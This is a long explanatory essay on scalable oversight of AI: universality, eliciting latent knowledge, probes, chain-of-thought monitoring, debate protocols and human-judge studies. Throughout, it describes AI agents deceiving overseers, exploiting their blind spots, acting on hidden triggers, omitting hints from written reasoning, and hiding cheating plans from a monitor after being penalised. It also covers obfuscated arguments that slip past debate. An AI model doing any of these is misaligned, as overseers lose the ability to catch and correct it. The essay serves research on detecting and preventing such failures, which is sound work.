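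For the proposal to work, the set of hints must always include at least one that would expose the agent, as the million pictures do here, and the agent must model the altered reward correctly. An agent that submits 10,000 copied paintings in training has a 99% chance of never receiving the penalty, and if it learns only from the rewards it receives, it will learn that copying is safe. For the strings, the penalty would have to be about 10³⁰ times as large, and no training run would ever include it.

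### Universality

In 2019 Christiano tried to define precisely what it means for an overseer to know everything the agent knows. He called this property *universality* and his provisional definition of it *ascription universality*. A universal overseer's beliefs already take into account whatever anyone could reasonably say the agent believes.

The definition must start with what an agent believes, but a neural network has no explicit list of its beliefs. One way to find them is to ask the network, but it might answer dishonestly or have no words for what it has learned. Another is to assume that it has a goal and infer what it must believe from how it acts. If a chess program gives up a pawn and we assume it is trying to win, we can infer that it considers the resulting position worth a pawn. A third way is to see how its output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 for a number and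 would have printed 0 if the number weren't prime, we can say it knows that the number is prime.

These methods can give different answers. A chess program might be trying to win or trying to play like a human, and each assumption implies different beliefs. Christiano required a universal overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to the agent, rather than trying to choose one method.

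He could not define "reasonable" exactly, but the method must not supply the knowledge itself. A program that answers "yes" to every question will say "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. It would be unreasonable to say the program knows the theorem is true, because all the knowledge came from the person interpreting the answer.

A commenter doubted that this gap could be closed. He had shown that one cannot infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without making assumptions about how it errs, and he thought the same was true of its beliefs. In his view, the person interpreting the agent partly decides what it believes.

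Christiano's next step was to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too much to require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, since learning a true fact can make someone less accurate about something else. He defined the comparison from the viewpoint of a third party, such as the developer. Let E be the developer's expectations, O(X) the overseer's estimate of some quantity X, and A(X) the estimate that a reasonable method ascribes to the agent. The overseer *dominates* the agent if

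E[X | Φ] = E[O(X) | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple statement Φ about the two sets of estimates. If Φ is "the overseer expects to sell 40 bottles of milk and the agent expects to sell 60", the developer must expect 40. Once she has heard the overseer's estimate, the agent's tells her nothing more.

No fixed overseer can dominate every possible agent, because someone can always build a more sophisticated agent. Christiano therefore asked for a family of overseers, each of which dominates agents up to a certain size and is only slightly larger than they are. He compared this to a universal computer, which can run any other computer's program with a modest slowdown.

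### Why the overseer's preferred action is then the right one

If the overseer dominates the agent, a short proof shows that her rewards point the agent towards the right actions. Let U(a) be how good the developer would consider action a to be if she knew everything about it. The overseer rewards each action with her estimate O(U(a)), and the agent takes the action with the highest reward. Suppose it takes a₁ rather than a₂, and let X = U(a₁) − U(a₂). Since a₁ earned more, O(X) is greater than 0. Let Φ be the statement that this is so. By the definition of dominance,

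E[X | Φ] = E[O(X) | Φ] > 0.

The developer therefore also expects a₁ to be better than a₂. She would expect this even if Φ also included the information that the agent believed a₂ was better, which rules out the possibility that the agent knows something against a₁ that the overseer missed. If an agent proposes a computer design with a backdoor that will work, a universal overseer knows about the backdoor and rates the design lower.

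The proof assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest reward, even in situations unlike its training. It also covers only what the agent knows now. For example, an agent might have learned to behave well until it sees evidence that someone has factored a certain enormous number, and then to do something harmful. Nobody can factor the number yet, and the agent may have no belief yet about what it will do when somebody does. Preventing such failures requires separately searching for situations where the agent would behave badly.

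The result also holds only from the developer's viewpoint. She has to trust the overseer over herself, so an overseer who lacks even one fact she knows fails the test. A proof might have to start from a more ignorant viewpoint to avoid this. Dai asked why that should reassure anyone, since an ignorant observer may expect no trick just because it knows too little to see one. Christiano gave the example of an observer who knows little chemistry. He thought people should be fairly happy if such an observer would expect an AI to turn out well, although the AI might still cause a chemical accident that any chemist would have predicted. He agreed that needing such a statement was odd and blamed the definition, which he expected to replace.

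### Knowing what a model knows without understanding how it works

Dai wondered whether informed oversight amounts to reverse engineering the trained model until the overseer understands it well enough to have designed it herself. If so, he thought, amplification would be a slow and restricted kind of hand programming, and could hardly keep up with ordinary machine learning, which developers use because it finds programs that nobody knows how to write.

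Christiano replied that the overseer needs to understand which facts the model knows, which requires less than fully understanding what it does. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose the grocer's computer finds that each extra degree of heat reduces milk sales by 1.7 bottles. She could not have found that number just by looking at the records, and running the regression is much easier than designing the line by hand. But she has the same records and knows how the computer chose the number, and Christiano thought a regression of this kind probably knows nothing that she does not.

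A universal overseer may likewise rely on an intuition because it works. Christiano and Dai discussed Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who stated many theorems without proving them. Someone who had checked enough of these theorems and found them true could reasonably trust his next one. The overseer must do more than check the intuition's track record if it also implies facts she cannot check.

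She might still reason from the intuition's record. Suppose one hypothesis is that the intuition always gives true statements, and the other is that it does so only in the cases she can check. Both predict success on everything she checks, so her checks never change the odds between them. If she starts by thinking the first is 20 times as probable as the second, it stays 20 times as probable after a thousand successes, and she can be about 95% confident in it. Dai objected that an iterated scheme has to rely on such judgements many times. With 14 independent intuitions at 95% each, the chance that all are reliable is less than half.

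Christiano did not think an unreliable intuition was usually a catastrophe. In his view, the dangerous case is a process that makes true statements to earn trust it will later exploit. Such a process contains a fact about itself that the overseer has to know but that its past statements do not reveal.

He also considered how hard it would be to extract the facts from several kinds of forecasting program. The simplest deduces things from general rules, for instance that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer can follow the deductions, see that the rules account for the historical record, and accept the rules and whatever else follows from them. Another program simulates a room atom by atom. The simulation may determine whether Alice is angry, but the overseer has to work out which atoms make up Alice and what anger looks like in terms of atoms.

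Christiano's strangest example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. It chooses the numbers that maximise a certain mathematical quantity while satisfying a list of constraints, then reads its forecast off a single entry. Each row corresponds to some uncertain fact about the world, so the other entries amount to forecasts too, but nobody has labelled the rows. The overseer can easily learn that the one entry is reliable, but to learn what the rest of the table implies, she has to work out what the other rows represent.

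Christiano hoped that finding the right labels would not be much harder than finding the program. The right labels would explain both why the constraints match what people already know and why the forecasts come true, so a careful reasoner should come to prefer them to the wrong ones. He called this discussion speculative. He was more worried about opaque programs that just work than about agents that design other agents by reasoning, because an overseer who understands the reasoning can see why the new agent should be trusted.

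### Beliefs held by the training process

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a definition based on the agent's beliefs could miss a dangerous agent that has no beliefs. A universal overseer would detect an agent's plan to deceive its developers. But suppose the agent were replaced with a huge table that lists what it would have done in every possible situation. The table would produce the same harmful actions by lookup, without planning, so an overseer who examined how it works would find no deceptive belief.

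Nobody will build a table that large, but Hubinger thought distillation could produce something similar. If part of the amplified overseer's thinking was deceptive, the distilled network may keep the conclusions and lose the reasoning behind them. His remedy was to include the beliefs of every system that helped produce the agent. This is easy to add to the definition but makes the practical task much bigger, because the overseer has to understand the training process as well as the finished network.

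Dai raised a related objection in the comments where he and Christiano had discussed forgone actions. The agent may never think about deceiving the overseer. Training may instead have strengthened a habit of thought, on some unrelated subject, because it led to an action she overrated and so earned a high reward. An overseer who reads every thought such an agent has will find nothing hostile, since the search that found her weakness took place during training.

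Hubinger suggested that the overseer inspect the agent repeatedly during training, with the help of an earlier version. If she finds an attack developing, she goes back to the last good version and trains again from there. If an attack persists once it appears, she can find where it began among a million versions in about 20 inspections, by checking the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on.

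The scheme relies on training to change the agent slowly and continuously. Dai doubted that future methods would be so gradual, since people sometimes see where a series of small improvements is heading and jump straight to the end. He also asked what looking for attacks would involve. Hubinger replied that this was the hard part and still a very open question.

### Why learned knowledge is hard to divide up

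Amplification gives the overseer knowledge that a person can reach by asking smaller questions. But a neural network gets much of its knowledge from *gradient descent*, which slightly adjusts all its parameters after each batch of examples to improve its answers. Over billions of examples, these adjustments build up patterns that may not correspond to any question a person would think to ask.

Suppose the grocer's agent has learned that on mornings when a particular combination of three goods has sold well, the chance of running out of milk is 51% instead of the usual 50%. The grocer needs about 10,000 such mornings to detect a one-point difference with any confidence, because the random error in the observed rate is then about half a point. For a helper who reads only 100 of them, the error is about five points, so the helper will report nothing unusual. If 100 helpers each read 100 mornings,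 they will all report nothing unusual, and the grocer will conclude from their reports that there is nothing to find.

If she knew which three goods to ask about, she could just have each helper send back two counts and add them up. But a shop with 1,000 goods has about 166 million combinations of three, and a pattern this weak will be hard to tell from the many that arise by chance. Gradient descent doesn't require anyone to pick out a combination to test, because each example changes all the parameters a little and useful patterns gradually gain influence. A network may use thousands of patterns like this one in a single forecast, none of which would be worth mentioning on its own.

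Dai suggested giving the overseer the training data, so that she would have the same memory as the agent. Christiano agreed that this was a reason to think informed oversight might be possible, but he saw no guarantee that she could use the data as effectively as the agent had. In the Bayesian model, she would have all the agent's evidence but might not reach all its conclusions.

### Writing down what the data taught

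Christiano proposed addressing this problem by having a machine search the data and record what it finds in a form people can read. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which is based on work with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version. The aim is to get the answers a person would give if she had learned from all the data the model learned from.

Suppose a developer has past cases x₁, x₂ and so on with known answers y₁, y₂ and so on, and new cases without answers. In ordinary training, he adjusts a network until it fits the past cases and hopes that it will do well on the new ones. In imitative generalisation, he searches for a text z, a set of notes about how the world works, that maximises

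log P(z) + log P(y₁ | x₁, z) + log P(y₂ | x₂, z) + …

A person supplies all these probabilities. P(z) is how plausible she finds the notes before seeing any data, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how probable she would find the right answer to case i after reading them. After the search, she reads the best notes and uses them to answer the new cases. A network that imitates her makes most of these judgements, because there are far too many cases for one person. Christiano specified that this network should be trained only to match her judgement, or that of an amplified overseer, and never to fit the data directly. Whatever the system learns from the data then has to go into the notes.

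Suppose the grocer's records show that milk sales fall when the school is closed and, by coincidence, on the third Thursday of most months. Suppose also that a note about third Thursdays makes the past sales five times as probable as a note about the school does. A network trained only to fit the records might learn the Thursday rule. But if the grocer considers the school note 100 times as plausible before taking the records into account, it is still 20 times as probable as the Thursday note afterwards. On a third Thursday when the school is open, the two notes lead to different orders, and the system follows the school note because of the grocer's judgement.

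This gives the overseer most of what she needs, if the notes are readable. A modern language model has learned so much that its notes would fill a library. No person could judge the plausibility of them all, so the amplified overseer would have to work in pieces, and her judgement of each piece might depend on the others. The notes might also be in terms that mean nothing to her, as the unlabelled table would be. According to a comment under *notes on learning the prior*, two ways remain to make such a system safe. The first is for simplified probability estimates to come close enough to everything the model has noticed that the remaining gap is smaller than the safety margin. The second is for the developer to extract the model's knowledge by some other method and restrict the model to acting on what people can read.

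*Imitative Generalisation* describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm because its open questions are so serious. That description was still fair in 2026, when most published work on the method was theoretical.

### Asking the model

A more direct approach is to train the model to report what it knows, but people can reward correct reports only where they can tell which reports are correct. In 2020 Christiano introduced the term *inaccessible information* for what a model knows but people cannot reliably get out of it. For example, people can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say against what she says. The model may make that prediction by working out what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts in the same way.

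*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers there train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. If the network has learned something like the law of gravity, the astronomers do not learn what it is from the predictions alone.

Information can also become accessible by transfer. A model trained to answer questions that people can check may also correctly answer questions they cannot check. But it may instead learn to say whatever its trainers will find convincing. Both habits produce the same answers on questions the trainers can check reliably, so the training data do not favour either.

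Honesty might have an advantage because it is simpler. A model that says what people want to hear first has to work out the truth and then decide what to say, while an honest one could stop after the first step. But a commenter pointed out that an honest model also has to choose which true statements to make and how much to explain, which also requires some idea of what its listener wants. Another commenter questioned whether there is always a single fact to report. If nobody can establish what Alice is really thinking, she may not have one definite thought.

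In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit Christiano founded, turned this into a research problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In this version, the man who wants protection from network attacks has a model that predicts what his monitors will show after each possible action. He trains a second network, the reporter, to read the model's internal activity and answer the question "Did anyone break in?" The reporter might translate the model's knowledge into an answer, or it might work out what the man would conclude from his monitors and give that answer instead. If someone breaks in and disables the alarm, the first kind of reporter answers yes and the second answers no.

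The man can add training cases in which more capable checkers, such as a team of experts or an amplified overseer, have found out what happened. This eliminates a reporter that copies his own conclusions. However capable the checkers are, though, a reporter that predicts their conclusions passes every test they can set. The researchers also tried penalising complicated or slow reporters, but found possible cases where honest translation would be the more complicated option.

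The Alignment Research Center has since worked mainly on mathematical ways to explain why a network behaves as it does, which might show when the network is producing a reassuring picture for an unusual reason. No general solution had appeared by 2026.

Christiano did not expect amplification or debate to be enough to align arbitrarily capable systems, because he thought both would eventually meet knowledge they could not bring out. He also thought that to act well on people's behalf, an AI needs access to information about how good a situation really is for them, but that it can become dangerous if it can plan effectively for some goal, even one that is easy to measure.

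### Reading the model's activity and its written reasoning

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside a network without training it to report. One common tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. A researcher shows the network statements she knows to be true or false, records the activity, and fits the probe to tell the two groups apart. She then applies it to statements she cannot judge. A probe is much simpler than a second neural network, so it has less capacity to compute what people would believe. But if the network itself represents what people would believe, the probe can detect that instead of the truth, because people's beliefs match the truth on the statements used to fit it.

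In 2025 several research teams tested such methods on language models trained to keep a secret or pursue a hidden aim. Investigators who did not know the secret or aim often found it, sometimes from the model's internal activity and sometimes by prompting the model in unusual ways. In these tests, the researchers had planted a definite answer that they could state in a sentence. A thousand weak patterns in till records cannot be summarized that way, and an investigator may not know when she has found them all.

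Written reasoning is easier to read. Many recent language models write out many intermediate steps before they answer or act, which an overseer, or another model working for her, can read. At best, this shows her which 100 arguments the agent found. If the agent writes that an order will look good to the grocer because she never counts the customers who leave, the grocer does not have to find that argument herself.

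The writing is incomplete, though, because patterns in the parameters can affect an answer without appearing in the text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two reasoning models test questions that contained hints to the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint well under half the time.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Researchers at OpenAI reported in the same year that a model under training wrote openly about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and that another model caught much of the cheating by reading this reasoning. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and went on cheating. Written reasoning, like Transluce's assistants, is therefore most useful to a developer who keeps it out of the reward, but that developer gives up a direct way to correct what it reveals.

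## Explanations, debate and proof

An overseer who searches an agent's activity or its written reasoning has to find the relevant arguments herself. Dai suggested to Christiano that the agent could do more of this work by attaching an explanation to each action it proposes, which the overseer would use as a hint when she rates the action. He did not expect a full theory every time. If nobody can say why an action works, the agent could point to evidence that it does for her to check.

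This would let the overseer approve some good actions it would otherwise refuse. An agent that has learned of the school closure could attach a note to its milk order, and the grocer could ring the school to check.

Christiano saw two problems. Sometimes the overseer needs a hint about why an action is bad, and the agent has an incentive to withhold it, as in the string puzzle. An agent can also know something from complicated regularities in its training data, such as thousands of weak patterns in the till records, and a hint is not enough to convey that knowledge.

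Explanations can also mislead their readers. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had people check factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those who read the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. They relied on it less when the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, though they still did no better than people with a search engine.

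### What an agent will choose to explain

Christiano considered rewarding the agent for its explanations as well as its actions. The reward would be the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how much she learned about it from the explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, showed that this scheme fails whenever a good explanation would lower the rating.

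Suppose a full explanation earns the agent 4 points. The agent has found an order that the grocer would rate at 10, or at −5 if she knew it would drive away regular customers. If the agent explains this, it earns −5 + 4, or −1. If it doesn't, it earns 10. The same rule can also make the agent pass over its best ideas. An excellent order that it cannot explain might earn 6, while a dull one that she rates at 3 earns 7 with a full explanation.

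Saunders proposed that the overseer rate each action before reading its explanation, but using what she learned from all earlier explanations. She would then reward the explanation only for what is new to her. The first time the agent proposes the harmful order, it earns 10 for the order and 4 for the explanation. She now knows about the customers, so she can decline to send the order. If the agent proposes the same order again, the agent earns −5 for the order and nothing for the explanation. Each order is a separate training episode, so the agent has no reason to save an explanation for later.

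The explanations have to teach the overseer to recognise a whole class of bad orders. Otherwise, the agent can change a detail and collect the reward again. Saunders listed other weaknesses. Explaining becomes harder to learn, because each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. The agent may learn a deceptive strategy before it learns to explain it, and the overseer cannot detect the deception in the meantime. The method also does not address deceptive actions that the agent cannot explain in general terms.

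### Debate

Christiano noted that Dai's suggestion leads naturally to debate, because a second AI can supply the reasons why an action is bad. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to train AI systems. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, usually a person, and the AI that the judge believes earns the reward. The proposal depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

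Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Filan in 2021 that debate is closely related to iterated amplification. In amplification, the helpers answer every smaller question, but in debate the two sides look only at the question they disagree about.

Suppose an agent submits the thousand-page accelerator design and claims that the machine will draw 90 megawatts, when the pages add up to 96. The design has ten chapters, each with ten sections of ten pages. An opponent disputes the total, so the agent has to give a figure for each chapter. The ten figures must add up to 90, so at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks chapter 7, and the agent breaks that chapter's figure into figures for its ten sections. The opponent picks one section, and the agent breaks its figure into figures for its ten pages.

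| Part of the design | Agent's claim (megawatts) | True figure (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole design | 90 | 96 |
| Chapter 7 | 12 | 18 |
| Chapter 7, section 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Page 628 | 0.1 | 6.1 |

The judge turns to page 628, reads 6.1, and rules against the agent. She has checked three sums and read one page, whereas a hierarchy of reports on the whole design needed 1,111 workers. If the agent's total had been right, it could have given true figures at every level, and any page the opponent picked would have matched them. With another round of argument, she could judge a design ten times as long by checking only one more sum.

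The opponent also has a reason to raise problems that the judge would never have asked about. If it notices that the magnet described on page 12 cannot tolerate the pump described on page 870, it can win by pointing the judge to those two pages.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version and settle the debate without understanding the program.

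As *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts, Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one written proof can settle problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

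### Flaws that neither side can find

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows which chapter to pick, but real debaters may not. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and human judges. They found several tricks dishonest debaters could use, and changed the rules to prevent them. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous word and settle on its meaning only once it knew what its opponent would say. For AI debaters, the remedy is cross-examination, in which one side questions a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate, when the copy does not yet know which meaning will be convenient.

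They had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. Both sides may know the error exists, but neither can say where it is.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims 8,051 is prime. A number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 90. The debater therefore makes three smaller claims: that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. The third is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97, and an opponent can find this in a few seconds. Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large random primes. The opponent can still run a quick test that shows it is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The opponent knows that one of the smaller claims is false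 but has to guess which.

If the opponent can only guess, it reaches the faulty page of the accelerator design in one debate out of a thousand. It can tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a good argument. If the judge ignores such complaints, she will approve bad actions that come with obfuscated arguments, but if she accepts them, she will refuse good actions that take a long argument to justify, which are the ones she hoped debate would let her approve. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might seriously limit both debate and amplification.

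Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras earlier dealt with this by making the debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person can judge. In the software example, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the program works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is short.

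### Prover–estimator debate

In the newer protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the *estimator*, no longer has to find the false subclaim and only states how probable it thinks each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the estimator gave probability p, and t is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, the prover's reward is t − p for saying "too low" and p − t for saying "too high". In a debate with several levels, the subclaim is itself broken down, and the reward at each level depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with its previous one. A person judges only the small claim at the last level.

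Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten it gains 0.1, and one time out of ten it loses 0.9, so its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though the estimator never finds the flaw. If all ten subclaims were true and the estimator gave the same probabilities, the prover would gain 0.1 every time.

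However, if a true claim rests on 1,000 subclaims, the estimator could give it a probability of 0 while doubting each subclaim by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the prover would then gain just 0.001. The protocol therefore rewards honest provers reliably only if their arguments are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

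If 40 of 60 studies find a drug effective, the claim that most of them do fails only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong. That requires each of the 40 to have a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A chain of 60 steps has a ρ of 60 if a single error breaks it.

For an argument with d further levels below the main claim, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average on nearly every question. It needs a stable way to divide the claim, and it must know the answer to every subclaim. Against a prover that answers only a fraction f of questions correctly, some estimator can hold the average payoff to at most

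f/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 0.0625, and one that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.05 + η. As long as η is less than 0.0125, training favours honesty. The limit on dishonest provers holds even if their arguments are unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims.

The computation the estimator needs grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

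Each step can therefore involve only a few subclaims. This doesn't necessarily rule out stability, because an argument from three true subclaims, any two of which are enough, has a ρ of 1.5. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Nobody can run the procedure that constructs it, because that procedure requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good.

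The protocol forgoes some good actions. If the only argument the prover can find for an action is unstable, the estimator can defeat it by raising small doubts, because the protocol cannot distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, and think people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. They also assume the human judge gets the small claims right, and leave systematic human errors to future work. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

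### Checking without understanding

A mathematical proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, since one false step ruins it, but a machine can check every step by applying fixed rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters might have to prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, and use prover–estimator debate for the rest. A mathematician who trusts the checking program can read a theorem and rely on it without following the proof, much as a chess player can rely on a tablebase.

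Some mathematics generated by AI now comes with such proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI released solutions by its Astra model to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. A 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs with no unproved steps. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model had generated the arguments and that its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness.

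When a proof has no formal version, an expert has to read it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI noted that the correctness of its attempts at a set of research problems was hard to establish without expert review.

An overseer who insists on following every argument can't use even the ten machine-checked results until someone explains them to her, though she could use them at once if she accepted machine-checked proofs. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* sets the stricter aim that, for every answer people rely on, a human should have fully understood why it is correct. A theorem that nobody has followed would not meet this aim, even if a machine has checked the proof.

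Someone still has to understand what the proof establishes. The formal statement may differ from what people meant, and a proof covers only what the statement includes. A proof that Yudkowsky's program solves Rubik's Cube would not show that the program sends no radio signals, unless someone had thought to include that in the statement.

### Checks that a person can carry out

Few proposals come with a formal proof, but a person may be able to test a claim by checking random parts of it. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier, who should accept true claims and reject false ones. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this idea to a human verifier who makes mistakes.

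Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ each time a check passes. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues proved that she will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, however cleverly the AI answers. She doesn't need access to the AI's internal workings.

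In one of their examples, a person checks a claim that one table of numbers is the product of two others. She picks some columns of the claimed product by tossing coins and adds them up. She works out what the sum should be from the two original tables, which takes far less work than multiplying them in full. If the product is wrong, this check exposes it at least half the time, so q is 0.5. If she performs each check correctly 99.1% of the time, her score is about 31 after the product passes five checks, and she needs only 20 to limit false acceptance to 5%. If the AI also gives an adequate answer 99% of the time, she accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the tables directly would be an exact test, but a person who gets that long calculation right only 93.8% of the time might accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time.

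Zhang and colleagues assumed these reliabilities and did not measure them. The direct calculation also meets both targets if its assumed mental load is halved. They also ran simulations in which a second AI replaced the person. The answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

Random checks are much less useful when a false claim may fail in only one place. Another of their examples is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If it fails only one, a random check misses the failure 95% of the time, and the organiser would need 59 random checks to pass to limit the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. She would do better to check all 20 requirements. With the error rates from the previous example, the guaranteed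 chance of accepting a good schedule after 59 checks would also be only about a third, because each check is another chance for a mistake.

Cryptographers solve this by having the prover encode its work redundantly, so that one false step affects a large part of the text and a few random checks will probably reveal it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests an oversight protocol based on such proofs. In its largest experiments, checking took less work than redoing the computation, but producing the proof took about 60 times as much work as the computation. The protocol also returns the prover to an earlier state before every question. The paper assumes this takes no work, although a real AI system would have to copy its state each time. A developer who has to stay competitive could not accept this much extra work for most actions.

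All these methods need a claim that is definitely true or false and a check that a false claim has a known chance of failing. Calculations, schedules, and programs with exact specifications can meet these conditions. The milk order cannot, because no list of requirements settles whether it was the right order for Thursday. Much valuable work falls between these cases. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science. Parts of the project are calculations, but evaluating the whole requires human judgement and would be very difficult even for an expert.

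### How well human judges do

Early studies of debate used reading comprehension. The debaters had read a story and the judge had not, which stood in for a difference in ability. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer questions about the story. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between people. Their judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge asks questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

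Those debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen, so debate gave the judge new evidence. An overseer who passes up a good action may already have the evidence but not have drawn the right conclusion from it. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information. The judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

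Some apparent successes of human oversight may not involve any checking. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses earlier work in which people seemed to benefit from a simple oversight method. It suggests that participants often answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 80% of the others, the pair scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 88%. This is better than either would do alone, although nobody has examined the model's reasoning. On harder questions, where the person knows only 5% of the answers, the pair scores 81%, which is barely better than trusting the model every time.

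Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on simple methods and found no overall advantage for either. In the main experiment, participants did research online after seeing the system's answers. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not they used the method being tested. The researchers caution that these null results are only weak evidence about more elaborate methods, such as debate.

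*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger debate study, with 507 participants in five experiments on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half the participants in each experiment began with a false general belief about their topic. They chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither could quote from a text hidden from the participants.

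Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the group began below 50% and ended only a little above what guessing would achieve. Of the participants who reported at least 85% confidence after reading a debate, 75% were right, but these participants made up only 28% of the sample. An overseer who acted only on such confident judgements would still be wrong a quarter of the time and would leave most questions undecided.

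Combining several judges helped. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups of judges, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave them no false beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%. In panels of copies of one model, an outvoted judge was more likely to abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one. Carro and colleagues thought this might challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though the pattern reversed in panels of different models. The statements the judges assessed required specialist facts more than long reasoning, and no outside experts had verified them, so the study is a limited guide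 to how people would judge an accelerator design.

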